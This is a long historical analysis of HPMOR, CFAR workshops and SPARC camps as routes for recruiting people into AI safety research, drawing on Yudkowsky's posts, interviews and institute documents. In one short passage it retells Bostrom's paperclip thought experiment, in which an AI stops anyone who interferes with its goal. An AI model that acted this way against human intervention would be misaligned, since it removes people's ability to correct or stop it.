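# Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality, CFAR workshops and SPARC camps as recruitment for AI safety

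## The organisations, the three channels and what counts as a recruit

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a fan novel that ran online from 2010 to 2015. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) holds workshops on reasoning, and the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a free camp for mathematically gifted teenagers. All three came out of one small community, centred on the San Francisco Bay Area, many of whose members believed that advanced artificial intelligence could end the human race and that almost nobody was working to prevent it. Some readers and participants later took up that work, but it is much harder to say how many did so because of the novel, a workshop or a camp.

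### The field around 2008

AI safety research is meant to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI. It includes technical work (how to build or check a system so that it does what people want), strategic work (what is likely to happen, and in what order) and policy work. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, use the narrower term "AI existential safety" for keeping AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. An AI safety researcher is someone whose paid or main work is research of this kind, which excludes donors and programmers who are worried about AI but work on something else.

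In the 2000s the work was almost all theory. Burden et al. describe the decade mainly through Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's best-known example, a very intelligent machine, which need not be malicious, has the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It works out that it would make more of them by turning the whole Earth into a factory, and that it should stop anyone who tries to interfere, since interference means fewer paperclips.

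Bostrom worked at Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with a grant that, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, would pay a few people for three years. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute in California. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's review of that institute's tax filings, includes a list of the papers and talks the institute's people produced in 2009. The list has eleven names: Michael Anissimov, Peter de Blanc, Ben Goertzel, Henrik Jonsson, Tom McCabe, Rolf Nelson, Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman, Nick Tarleton and Yudkowsky.

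Even eleven is a generous count, because Anissimov handled the institute's media work, de Blanc was a visiting fellow, and Goertzel's work there was on OpenCog, a project to build a general AI. With Bostrom and a few colleagues at Oxford included, a reasonable guess for the whole world is a dozen or so people, several of them part-time. In *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), an invitation to volunteers, Salamon called the number of people tackling the problem "frighteningly small".

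The AI safety field stayed small for years. As late as 2014, two institutes, Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, did nearly all the work and spent a combined $1.75 million, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) who was around in 2015 recalls at most 30 people doing such research then. The analysis itself puts the field in 2025 at about 600 full-time posts in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. That count includes advocacy groups and government offices as well as researchers, and it relies on rough estimates of each organisation's size, based on staff pages and published output. Even so, differences in counting can't explain a rise from a dozen people to several hundred.

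### The institute, LessWrong and the Sequences

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the institute's first official mission from its tax forms: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe a machine whose actions on the whole benefit humanity. From 2007 the mission also included fostering a community of researchers. Historians of the field cannot date exactly when the institute stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to its dangers. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

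Yudkowsky was born in 1979 and never attended college. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist Horgan asked him what he tells people at parties when they ask what he does. Yudkowsky said he calls himself a decision theorist, a co-founder of MIRI or, at the right sort of party, a writer of fiction.

Most of Yudkowsky's early readers knew him as an essayist. The economist Robin Hanson started a blog called Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky published a very long series of posts there on probability, self-deception and AI. He finished the series, known as the Sequences, in April 2009. Two months earlier he had opened LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI that started with his Overcoming Bias posts, and the rationalist community formed around the forum.

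On its page of accomplishments for 2009, which Timelines quotes, the institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation). It added that many participants in its Visiting Fellows programme had first discovered the institute through LessWrong.

### The three channels

HPMOR began on 28 February 2010 and ended on 14 March 2015, after 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words. Its main departure from J. K. Rowling's story is that Harry's aunt Petunia has married a scientist, so Harry has grown up on science and science fiction by the time he arrives at Hogwarts. When Professor McGonagall turns into a cat, he complains that she has broken the conservation of energy. The book was free to read. By early 2017 it had nearly 33,000 reviews on the main fan fiction site, according to Fanlore's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and fans had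 translated parts of it into fifteen languages and recorded all of it as a podcast with 110 voice actors. Yudkowsky's notes directed readers to LessWrong and the Sequences, and the book's website promoted the Singularity Institute and CFAR.

CFAR is a nonprofit that Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded in 2012. It developed alongside the Singularity Institute, which announced CFAR's name in a progress report that May. The standard workshop, as *What's going on at CFAR?* describes it, is a retreat of four and a half days for about 25 guests, with a dozen or so staff and volunteers. Guests take classes in techniques such as goal factoring, which means listing the aims an activity serves and looking for a better way to reach each one, and then try the techniques on problems from their own lives. They also talk a great deal. CFAR intended guests to make friends,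 and many told the organisers that they had done so for the first time since college. CFAR counts 1,317 alumni, which would be some fifty workshops at the usual size. It is much smaller now, and describes itself as a mostly remote organisation with around eight part-time curriculum developers. It held two workshops in late 2025 and early 2026, and CFAR (2026) announced another for 30 September to 4 October.

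SPARC began in 2012 as a two-week summer camp for high-school students, many of whom have placed highly in national or international mathematics competitions. Salamon's 2010 call for fellows had listed "a tendency to win math competitions" among the traits the institute was looking for. CFAR handles the camp's money, but volunteers did most of the work in the early years. When the foundation Open Philanthropy made a grant to the camp in 2016, the key people were Salamon, Critch, the mathematician Yan Zhang, and two graduate students in computer science and AI, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt. Only Salamon was paid for the work. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* puts the camp's 2015 budget at about $90,000. CFAR spent $920,000 that year. A later camp, the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), followed the same model.

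The three channels reached very different numbers of people. The novel had a large, unselected worldwide audience, most of whom presumably read it simply as fiction. CFAR saw each guest for less than a week, but had one staff member or volunteer for every two guests. SPARC took very few people, all of them young and years away from being able to hold a research job, so its results would take the longest to appear.

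### Indirect and direct recruitment

Recruitment is indirect when something other than AI risk draws people in and AI risk comes up later, and direct when people hear from the start that AI risk is the subject. Salamon's 2010 call is a clear case of direct recruitment. It opens with the statement that the institute is working to avert human extinction, and it offers flights, room and board to people who will come and help for anything from a week to three months.

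In its first weeks, LessWrong exposed the same readers to both indirect and direct recruitment. The forum temporarily banned discussion of AI until after April 2009, so a newcomer that spring would have found a site about thinking clearly. The institute nevertheless posted *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* there, explaining that the post was exempt from the ban because it was urgent.

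Most real cases are mixed in this way. HPMOR is a story about a boy wizard, but a reader who looked at the author's notes could find the Singularity Institute within minutes. SPARC taught reasoning and mathematics, but the summary of a project that won it a grant in 2015 included plans for two classes on the effects of AI on society and listed AI safety research as a career for pupils to consider. Cases differ in how long the other subject remains the focus, and in whether people know at the time that it may lead to AI safety.

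A channel can also recruit people indirectly even if nobody planned it. The presence of HPMOR readers in AI safety may show such an effect, but evidence that it was intended has to come from what the makers said. Yudkowsky, for example, publicly explained why he taught rationality before arguing about AI.

### Three strengths of "recruit"

"HPMOR recruited her" can mean at least three things, and the number of recruits depends heavily on which one the speaker has in mind.

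The weakest claim is first contact, which means that a person first encountered the ideas about AI risk, or the people who hold them, through the channel. The institute's remark that many of its fellows had discovered it through LessWrong is only a claim of first contact. A stronger claim is stated influence, which means that the person says the channel was important in bringing them into the field. The strongest claim is counterfactual, which means that the person would not be in the field without the channel.

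Nadia, an invented researcher, is fifteen in 2011 when a school friend sends her a link to HPMOR. She finishes all the published chapters in a week, follows the author's notes to LessWrong, and reads there for the first time that AI might be dangerous. She later studies computer science. In 2016 a lecturer offers her a project on AI safety. She enjoys it, and five years later AI safety is her job. Judged by first contact, Nadia is clearly an HPMOR recruit.

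Now suppose the friend never sends the link. Nadia still studies computer science. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* comes out in 2014, and her fellow students pass it around. In 2016 the lecturer offers the same project, and Nadia takes it. She ends up in the same job, perhaps a year later. By the counterfactual test, HPMOR did not recruit her, though it may have brought her in sooner, and an extra year of a researcher's work has some value. Whether she counts under stated influence depends on what she says, and possibly on when she is asked, since she might name the novel at twenty and the lecturer at thirty.

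The counterfactual test can also count people whom the first-contact test misses. Suppose Nadia had read Bostrom first, been unpersuaded, and taken a job at a bank, and a CFAR workshop had then persuaded her to leave it for safety research. There would be a strong case for counting her as a CFAR recruit, even though her first contact was through Bostrom.

Real cases are rarely all or nothing, so the counterfactual strength is better put as a difference between two probabilities:

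counterfactual impact = P(in the field, with the channel) − P(in the field, without it)

Suppose Nadia, who read HPMOR, had a 90% chance of becoming a safety researcher with the novel and would have had an 80% chance without it. The novel would then get credit for a tenth of a researcher, and ten people like her would add up to one. But nobody can observe what her chance would have been without the novel. Researchers can report where they first heard of AI risk and what they think influenced them, but they may misremember, or give too much credit to things they loved as teenagers. Their survey answers about what they would have done otherwise are guesses. Comparing participants with similar people who narrowly missed a place would give better evidence. A camp or workshop with more applicants than places could in principle make this comparison, but it isn't possible for HPMOR because anyone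 can read it.

Adding up recruits across channels can count the same person more than once. If Nadia had read HPMOR, attended SPARC and gone to a CFAR workshop, she could be counted under all three. The counterfactual test doesn't prevent this, because if she would have dropped away if any one of the three had been missing, each made the whole difference. Teachers should also be counted separately from pupils. Christiano and Steinhardt both went on to lead AI safety research groups, but they were running SPARC, so their careers are not evidence of the camp's effect on its pupils.

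The date of entry also matters, because first contact through one of the three channels is better evidence of a counterfactual recruit for 2010 than for 2020. In 2010 a curious teenager had few ways of hearing a serious argument about AI risk, and someone who met it through HPMOR might well not have met it elsewhere for years. That changed after 2014. Burden et al. describe the attention from *Superintelligence* and from rapid progress in machine learning as a rallying cry for talent and money. The public release of ChatGPT in late 2022 then brought the subject to a much wider public.

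A list of researchers who once read HPMOR, however long, therefore leaves most questions unanswered. What did Yudkowsky, Salamon and the others say they were trying to do, and did they say it at the time or only afterwards? What happened to a reader, a guest or a pupil between the first chapter or class and a job in the field? How many people count as recruits under each of the three strengths, and how much money, and time from people who could have been doing research themselves, did it take to recruit them? Some people were put off by the novel or the community, some were harmed in the community, and some used what they had learned about AI to build it. A fair count has to weigh them against the recruits. Finally, did gathering a community first and raising AI risk afterwards reach people whom a plain announcement would have missed?

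## 2006 to 2011: why rationality was taught before AI risk was raised

In February 2009, a few weeks before LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky published his reasons for teaching rationality first in *And say no more of it*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He admitted to many ulterior motives for his blogging. One of the simpler ones was to "produce rationalists" first and then "try to recruit some of them". By rationalists he meant people who can "shut up and multiply", his phrase for working out the numbers in a decision and acting on the answer even when it feels wrong.

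Yudkowsky turned to teaching rationality because he had tried for years to launch a movement around the Singularity, the expected arrival of machines that are smarter than people and can improve themselves, and "it just wasn't getting traction". He repeated this account in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009), writing that he gave up and "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". In a 2011 interview, he again said he had spent a few years failing to get other people involved, and had then gone back to explain the basics.

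The February post came before LessWrong opened, so it is evidence of the plan for the forum at the time, rather than a later interpretation by Yudkowsky or his critics. His reason for starting the Sequences is less clear, because he had been writing them for more than two years by then and these statements are his recollection.

### The argument

Reconstructed from these texts, the argument has four premises:

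1. The case for working on AI risk is hard to follow without certain habits of thought.
2. People can learn those habits from essays and classes.
3. People who learn them will tend to accept the case.
4. A few of those people will be able to do the research.

Yudkowsky joked in the 2011 interview that saving the world through AI research can't compete with a society for treating rare diseases in cute kittens. He was explaining why the case for the research is hard to follow. A donor who goes by feeling will pick the kittens. To prefer the research, the donor has to notice that sympathy hardly grows with the number of victims (scope insensitivity) and that a warm feeling about a cause is not evidence that it does much good (the affect heuristic). The donor also has to ask how much difference the next dollar would make, weighted by the chance that it makes any.

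Multiplying the stakes by the chance of helping isn't enough by itself, because when the stakes are the whole human race, even a one-in-a-billion chance can have a higher expected value than helping kittens. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. According to his published notes (Karnofsky 2011), he rejected arguments from tiny probabilities, and the staff said they did too. A supporter therefore had to believe that the danger was real and that the institute had a fair chance of reducing it. That belief depends partly on a view of what minds are. Yudkowsky wrote in February 2009 that mathematically able people would first have to grasp "cognitive naturalism on a deep gut level", roughly the view that thinking is a natural process that a machine could also carry out.

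The idea that people can learn such habits was more a hope than a finding. *Common Interest of Many Causes* belongs to *The Craft and the Community*, a series of posts from March and April 2009 about communities that could get better at reasoning together. LessWrong's summary describes the series as action items and warnings for anyone who might build such a community, and not yet a complete recipe. In 2011 Yudkowsky said that the ideal rules of reasoning are short and well understood, but that human errors are complicated and have to be corrected one by one. He was planning a 27-chapter book to correct some of them, for readers who could multiply and divide.

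Yudkowsky gave much less attention to the step from reasoning well to agreeing about AI. In his post *Rationality*, he wrote that many causes benefit when rationality spreads, because it takes a little more rationality than usual to see their case, and he called this a "not-so-hidden agenda" of LessWrong. He gave atheism and the legalization of marijuana as examples, and his own institute as an unusually extreme case. But supporters of almost any unpopular cause think that clearer thinkers would agree with them, and some of those causes contradict each other, so the claim needs separate support for each cause. The post doesn't provide that support for AI.

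Yudkowsky expected that most of the people he taught would never work on AI. "You can't capture all the value you create", he wrote, and trying to do so could backfire. If supporters of other causes also taught some general reasoning, each cause would lose some of the people it trained and gain some trained by others.

There were also practical reasons that didn't depend on anyone's conclusions about AI. Rationality was already widely respected, so people were more willing to hear about it. It also gave them something to do. Yudkowsky used an old example of a lawyer who spends an hour serving in a soup kitchen, when an extra hour at the law firm would pay for five people to serve there. The hour of serving is inefficient, but it keeps the lawyer involved and makes later donations more likely. AI research had no similar work for outsiders, whereas a rationality movement could have them hand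 out flyers, hold events on campus or write to newspapers.

Yudkowsky had also come to distrust the institute's way of asking for help. It had told people that helping was the best thing anyone could do, and this had not worked well. The X Prize Foundation had done much better by telling rich people about a cool thing they could do. Yudkowsky thought the word "best" added little motivation but raised the burden of proof and invited people to compare the project with every other good cause they knew.

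### The ban on AI as a topic

LessWrong temporarily banned discussion of AI, the subject for which Yudkowsky hoped to recruit. The forum's "About" page listed the Singularity and artificial general intelligence as topics to avoid, to prevent "topic drift while this community blog is being established". The ban ran to the end of April, about eight weeks after the early March launch date given by the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, members joked about "The Institute that Must Not be Named". At least some of them took the rule seriously. When one thread drifted towards AI that spring, a member said the discussion should stop because the topic was closed until May.

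Yudkowsky had announced the ban in *And say no more of it*. He thought he had written too much about the Singularity in the previous months, and he apologised to readers who had no interest in it. He also worried that a forum meant for a general audience would narrow and disappear. His main reason was that, in his experience, people who thought handing out flyers for rationality was useful in itself and might also help a Friendly AI project were less keen to do it than people who thought it was only useful in itself. Despite having an extra reason to hand out flyers, they found it trivial next to building the AI.

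Once the ban ended, he wanted Friendly AI to be one cause among several that members sometimes discussed. "Anything more would poison the community", he wrote. He called it destructively greedy to try to steer every conversation towards one's own cause, and expected members to vote down comments that did so.

One commenter objected that this was impossible, since a person can maximise only one thing, and anything done for the sake of recruiting must make the teaching worse. Yudkowsky told the objector to imagine people who are not perfect reasoners. He seems to have meant that real people leave when they notice somebody steering them, so a recruiter who pushes less may end up with more recruits. On that reading, his reply answers the objection, but it makes sincerity part of the recruiting method, which some readers will find uncomfortable. Another commenter, who had come for the AI material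 and had been reading for two months, asked him to bring it back, so direct recruitment was evidently working on at least one person.

Few of the other causes came to LessWrong to recruit. A later commenter on the same post wanted the forum separated from the institute. Someone replied that other causes could recruit there too, and asked why none had, given that Yudkowsky had repeatedly said they were welcome. In 2012 GiveWell explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why it did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. It posted the piece only on LessWrong because it believed everyone who would be interested would see it there. By then, at least in GiveWell's view, the forum's readers and the institute's audience were largely the same people.

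### The two routes in numbers

The following figures are invented to show how the two routes compare. A direct pitch about AI risk reaches 10,000 strangers and persuades 1 in 5,000 to take up the work, which yields 2 researchers. A set of essays on clear thinking reaches 100,000 readers. Of these, 2% join the community around the essays, and 1% of those who join later take up the work, which yields 20:

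researchers = people reached × share who join × share of joiners who take up the work

The indirect route looks ten times better only because its audience is larger. A reader of the essays has a 1% of 2% chance of becoming a researcher, or 1 in 5,000, which is the same as for a stranger who hears the pitch. Changing one or two of the numbers at a time shows how easily the advantage disappears.

| Invented case | People reached | Join | Joiners who take up the work | Researchers |
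|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pitch | 10,000 | n/a | n/a (1 in 5,000 of all reached) | 2 |
| Essays, as above | 100,000 | 2% | 1% | 20 |
| Essays with a smaller audience | 10,000 | 2% | 1% | 2 |
| Essays that few readers stay for | 100,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 2 |
| A community that rarely turns to AI | 100,000 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |
| A community that hears about AI constantly | 100,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 10 |

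The last row shows the case Yudkowsky feared. Constant talk of AI doubles the share of members who take up the work but drives away three quarters of those who would have joined, so half as many people take up the work. He had only his own experience to judge whether real readers behave this way.

The institute had a real figure only for reach. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) put LessWrong's audience at over 100,000 unique visitors a month, with local groups in London, New York, Paris and more than twenty other places. The Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference on advanced technology, drew about 1,000 people. LessWrong's monthly audience was about a hundred times larger, although a visitor to the site may have read only half a page, whereas attending the conference took a weekend.

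The sum also doesn't account for how much time each route takes or how many recruits would have joined anyway. A lecture takes a few days to prepare, while Yudkowsky spent more than two years on the essays and did little AI research during that time. If 15 of the 20 recruits would have found the field some other way, the essays added only five. Recruits from the direct pitch who would have joined anyway should be subtracted too.

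### Reasoning or company

If many LessWrong readers came to worry about AI, they might have reasoned their way to that view or picked it up from a writer they admired and the friends they made through him. The argument for indirect recruitment holds only if the first explanation is largely true.

Karnofsky is a useful case because he was used to comparing charities and had no stake in this one. On GiveWell's blog in 2010, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He did not think the institute was a good place to donate. In the 2011 interview, he agreed that an AI with the wrong goals could end humanity, but he doubted that the institute's work would help, partly because the people best placed to judge its arguments mostly ignored them. His case supports the premise only in part, because it shows that a careful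 outsider could accept the danger and still decline to join the effort.

The institute's staff told him about Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for a good rebuttal. He found none and became a donor. His search is better evidence than a fan's agreement because he looked for reasons to disagree. But he searched for only days, in the region where sympathy for the idea was probably strongest.

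Ben Goertzel, who had worked on the OpenCog project at the institute, was not persuaded. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he noted that an intense interest in rationalism was characteristic of the institute's circle. Yet he had found no clear logical argument for the institute's central fear, though he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. If he was right, readers who shared the fear had either assembled the argument themselves or taken it on trust. A LessWrong member made a similar complaint in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, asking whether he was supposed to "just believe Eliezer Yudkowsky". The post drew over 500 comments, so the forum at least did not suppress the question.

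The member who put this worry most sharply was also a regular on the forum. He or she argued that training in rationality should make people visibly more successful in ordinary life. If LessWrong did little for its readers' everyday success but convinced many of them to support Friendly AI, it was probably teaching something other than rationality. Another view in the same discussion was that a teacher of reasoning who deliberately changes the pupils' goals has failed. A defender replied that lessons which correct errors in thinking are different from lessons which push a particular goal, and that whether they work is a separate question. This is fair, but it doesn't answer the argument about everyday success, which proposes a way to test what LessWrong was teaching.

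One member recalled staying at the institute's house for about a week during a workshop on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. He wrote that his values shifted noticeably just from living among more altruistic people, and that the effect largely wore off after he left. His account is some evidence that company influenced people's values, since a change brought about by argument would presumably have lasted beyond the visit.

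In the 2011 interview, Yudkowsky described a salesman who first writes down that a certain box contains the diamond and then fills the page above with arguments for it. He called this rationalization, because the conclusion came before the evidence. A reasoning course designed to produce supporters for a project is a little like this. In his defence, much of what he taught, such as what counts as evidence and how to change one's mind, would be worth knowing even if AI were harmless, and he wrote in 2009 that without the problem of Friendly AI he would probably have spent his whole life on human rationality. But he both taught the habits of reasoning and argued for his conclusion about AI, often on the same blog, so we can't tell from his readers' agreement whether the habits or the arguments persuaded them. Agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from people who had learned to reason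 well from a teacher with no view on AI.

Yudkowsky's prominence may also have put off potential recruits. He had written that he knew of no one else who could take over his project. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a 2010 LessWrong post, argued that readers would take such remarks as a claim that his work mattered more than almost anyone else's. Outsiders could not check this claim, the post said, and almost no one who might have helped would believe it.

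### The fellows, the camps and the first results

The institute kept up some direct recruitment throughout. Its Visiting Fellows worked on decision theory, models of friendliness and why there is no sign of alien civilisations. The programme cost about $15,000 a month, according to Karnofsky's notes. That comes to $180,000 over a full year, more than a third of the institute's spending of roughly $500,000. Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, saw it mostly as a way for interesting people to meet the staff, and said it had almost paid for itself in donations.

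The programme in that form was due to end in March 2011. The institute's next one was Rationality Boot Camp, planned for the first week of June to mid-August, and it also held a Rationality Minicamp that year. Within a few months, the institute had moved from a programme openly about AI risk to camps whose stated subject was reasoning. In its plan that August, it did not say how many people took part in either camp or what they did next. One forum member guessed that the organisers had picked unusually altruistic people for the Minicamp and that it had made some of them more so.

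Overall, there were few results by then. Soon after the plan came out, a LessWrong member told the institute that the years Yudkowsky had spent on the two blogs had not produced one full-time Friendly AI researcher for its staff, though a few people were almost certainly doing more and better research because of the Sequences. A researcher at the institute did not dispute that none had joined the staff full-time. He said a growing number of talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing serious commitment, including some in AI PhD programmes, but the institute had not had much of a core team for them to join. He thought it could assemble a competent team from people he already knew if it had enough money.

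His answer points to funding as a limit that the two-route sum leaves out. If twenty people are willing to do the research but nobody can pay them, the number of new researchers is close to zero. The early count is also a poor guide to the method, since a student who discovered LessWrong in 2009 could still have been in graduate school in 2011. In the clearest success of those years, LessWrong's discussions of decision theory attracted people with a strong interest in the subject, some of whom became research associates of the institute. This success was only partly indirect, because they had come to a forum about rationality but took up the work because of its open research problems.

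The Singularity Institute's August 2011 plan used both routes. The institute intended to cultivate LessWrong and the wider community "as a resource", and wanted more critical thinkers "for use in recruiting, project implementation, and fundraising". This was much blunter than Yudkowsky's insistence in 2009 on caring about the community for its own sake. Staff would also visit universities, programming contests and the Math Olympiad to look for researchers. If yearly donations rose by $500,000, the institute would run a two-week summer programme in which students of olympiad standard would try its research.

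The institute wanted a new organisation to take over the rationality teaching it had tried in the two camps, so that its own staff could concentrate on Friendly AI. CFAR became that organisation the following year. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013), Yudkowsky described his tactics as holding research workshops and leaving the growth of the community to CFAR as far as possible.

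## 2010 to 2015: what HPMOR was meant to do and whom it reached

HPMOR began as a break from Yudkowsky's nonfiction book on rationality, which had been going badly since early 2010 and which he was still planning in 2011. About two months after the first chapter, he wrote in an author's note, quoted on Fanlore, that he had started the story partly to "prove to myself that I could still write thousands of words per day". The story had to be easier work than the book. This reason was unrelated to AI or recruitment.

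### What Yudkowsky said, in date order

Other notes asked readers to pass the story on. In one, Yudkowsky joked that Hermione would be sad if they didn't help spread rationality. He then directed them to the Sequences on LessWrong, "the true existence of which this fic is but a shadow". Fanlore gives no date for that note, but the teaching was in the story almost from the beginning. On 31 March 2010, when HPMOR was a month old, a member of the fan forum Dark Lord Potter complained that it rehashed everything on the author's favourite website.

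In August 2011 Yudkowsky used the story to raise money. The Singularity Institute had a donor who would match up to $125,000 in gifts that month, but only $39,000 had come in. Yudkowsky had already finished some chapters and offered to release one every six days. The gap would shrink to five days if donations reached $50,000, four at $75,000 and three if the institute raised the full amount. "I hadn't meant to do anything like this", he wrote. One reader objected that the novel had until then been separate from the institute, so people could learn from the story without accepting the institute's claims or even knowing about them. Another thought the offer of a chapter a few days sooner put no real pressure on anybody.

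The story got its own website in February 2012. In his preface on the main fan fiction site, Yudkowsky directed readers to the new site for fan art, a podcast and a guide to learning everything Harry knows, and advertised "Open job positions at a related nonprofit". In June 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, wrote a post calling HPMOR one of its best tools for reaching young mathematicians and computer scientists. He was describing how the book had turned out to be useful. By then Yudkowsky had already written much of it, including 365,000 of its roughly 660,000 words in the first nine months.

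*Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is Yudkowsky's fullest account of why he wrote HPMOR. It is an imaginary conversation, mostly written in 2014, in which a sceptic called Pat Modesto asks the Yudkowsky of 2010 why he is writing fan fiction if he thinks the world needs saving. He answers that he wants to know whether his writing has slowed down in general or only on the book. He adds that the story takes little mental energy, which he runs out of sooner than time. He is also unhappy that writers give supposedly brilliant characters dozens of languages or a British accent but not good judgement, and he wants to see such a character done right at least once.

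Pat asks how a book with intelligent characters would help save the world. The younger Yudkowsky says that nonfiction conveys facts and fiction conveys experiences. He worries that two years of blogging have not taught enough real skill, and he hopes that readers will learn what a blog post could not teach by seeing from the inside how a character tries to be rational. Pat suggests that he expects readers to absorb the experience of being rational and thinks this will eventually matter to saving the world, and he replies, "Mm, more or less."

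A masked stranger, who is the Yudkowsky of 2014, finds this answer far too modest and says that his younger self is taking care not to reveal what he really hopes the book will do. The stranger doesn't say what that hope was, but he later lists the book's successes. The last is that it inspired a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world contest for school pupils, to attend several workshops at MIRI. But he also says that in real life he never asked himself how many people would read the book or how much one character could affect them. This suggests that he didn't design the book as a recruitment campaign, since he would then presumably have asked both questions.

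Yudkowsky came closest to calling the book a recruitment device in HPMOR's *Author’s Note 119* (2015), which he published as the serial was ending. He told readers that MIRI needed a new executive and was "very much looking for competent mathematicians" to work on aligning advanced AI with human values. He also gave two examples of plans that are hard to explain briefly. He said that two years of blogging about rationality had been the best way to get a nonprofit ready to make mathematical progress on that problem, and that a Harry Potter fan fiction would be "a good way to recruit International Mathematical Olympiadists". He didn't say whether he already believed this about the fan fiction in 2010 or only after the medallist turned up.

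He returned to the subject of teaching in later interviews. He told Horgan that he could use diagrams to explain a proof of Bayes's rule, the formula for how far new evidence should shift a belief. But to make somebody feel what it is like to reason that way, he said, he had to write a story in which a character does it. In *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, Gretta interviewed him at length in 2025 about the characters, the plot and the rules of magic. Recruitment did not come up, but this is weak evidence either way because she was asking about craft. She did ask HPMOR's fans twice to pre-order his new book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

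### An aim from the start, or a use found later

When Emmett Shear became OpenAI's interim chief executive in November 2023, reporters noticed that a minor character in HPMOR has his name. 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* described the novel as "written explicitly as a recruiting tool". The article gives no source for this, and its writer says they had not read the book. Later, it gives the novel's purpose as exposing people to rational thinking, a different and much better documented aim. The article also names Yudkowsky as CFAR's founder, although other people founded it.

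Fanlore quotes a fan who wrote in 2011 that Yudkowsky's eventual aim was to recruit more people to his "cult" and so get more donations. A friendlier fan thought he was writing fan fiction to get people to read his blog about logical fallacies, and admired him for succeeding.

There is good evidence that Yudkowsky wanted to teach rationality from early on. His later account fits with the complaint from March 2010, and a year before the first chapter he had written that he meant to produce rationalists and then recruit some of them. A popular novel that taught rationality would serve that plan whether or not he had it in mind while writing. It is much less clear that he meant this book to recruit AI researchers. He apologised for the fundraising and said he hadn't intended it. The job advertisement and Muehlhauser's post date from 2012 or later, and the remark about olympiad contestants from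 2015. HPMOR looks most like a side project meant to teach, which the institute used once the book had an audience. The stranger's hint about unspoken hopes leaves some room for a more deliberate plan, but nothing Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 confirms one.

### How a story about wizards could lead to AI

Much of the book consists of Harry applying a technique from the Sequences to a problem in the wizarding world. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, a long and mostly hostile commentary by the pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1, describes a scene from the fourth chapter, set in Gringotts, the wizards' bank. Harry asks a goblin what the bank would charge to turn a large lump of silver into coins. The goblin says he will check with his superiors, but Harry asks him to guess, and he guesses about 5%.

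Harry sees at once that he could get rich. In Rowling's world, seventeen silver Sickles make one gold Galleon. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that the two coins weigh the same, and that outside the wizarding world an ounce of gold buys 50 ounces of silver. Harry takes one ounce of gold out, buys 50 ounces of silver, pays the bank its 5% to make coins, and changes them back into gold:

50 × 0.95 ÷ 17 ≈ 2.8 ounces of gold

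He has nearly tripled his money, and he can repeat the trade until his own trading moves the prices. A reader learns from this to look for places where the same thing has two prices, and to settle for a rough number when a better one wouldn't change the decision. Even if the fee were 10%, Harry would come out with about 2.6 ounces, so he has no reason to wait for the goblin's superiors.

A less obvious lesson of the scene is that a clever eleven-year-old can spot in a minute what a whole society of adults has missed. This irritated su3su2u1, who complained that Yudkowsky makes the wizarding world foolish so that Harry can point it out. But someone who finds the scene plausible may be more willing to believe that a few people in California have noticed a danger that most computer scientists have ignored.

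A scene in chapter 25 teaches a harder skill, how to drop a theory. Harry is trying to work out where magic comes from. He supposes that the wizards' distant ancestors instructed some source of magic to lift objects only when a person says "Wingardium Leviosa". Then he slumps over the breakfast table. Yudkowsky explained in his interview with Gretta that Harry has realized the theory is wrong. The phrase sounds like mangled Latin and can't be more than several hundred years old, but magic is thousands of years old, so the ancestors could not have chosen those words.

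Gretta had read the chapter and missed this. She still believed the part of Harry's theory that says wizards inherit magic through a special chromosome. In Yudkowsky's own scheme, ordinary people instead carry a chromosome that suppresses magic. Yudkowsky said that many readers were confused, and that if he could add one word to the book, it would be "Contradiction", right after the spell. The scene is a good exercise for readers who notice the problem but teaches the rest very little, so people who enjoyed the book didn't necessarily absorb its methods.

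Some readers did practise, by trying to solve the book's mysteries, which Yudkowsky promised in the preface were "solvable, and meant to be solved". Because the book came out in instalments, fans could spend months arguing about clues. Yudkowsky was so impressed by the joint efforts of the book's Reddit forum that in 2015 he considered writing a new novel in which readers would bid on what the hero did next. This group puzzle-solving was close to what people did on LessWrong, and readers had company while they learned.

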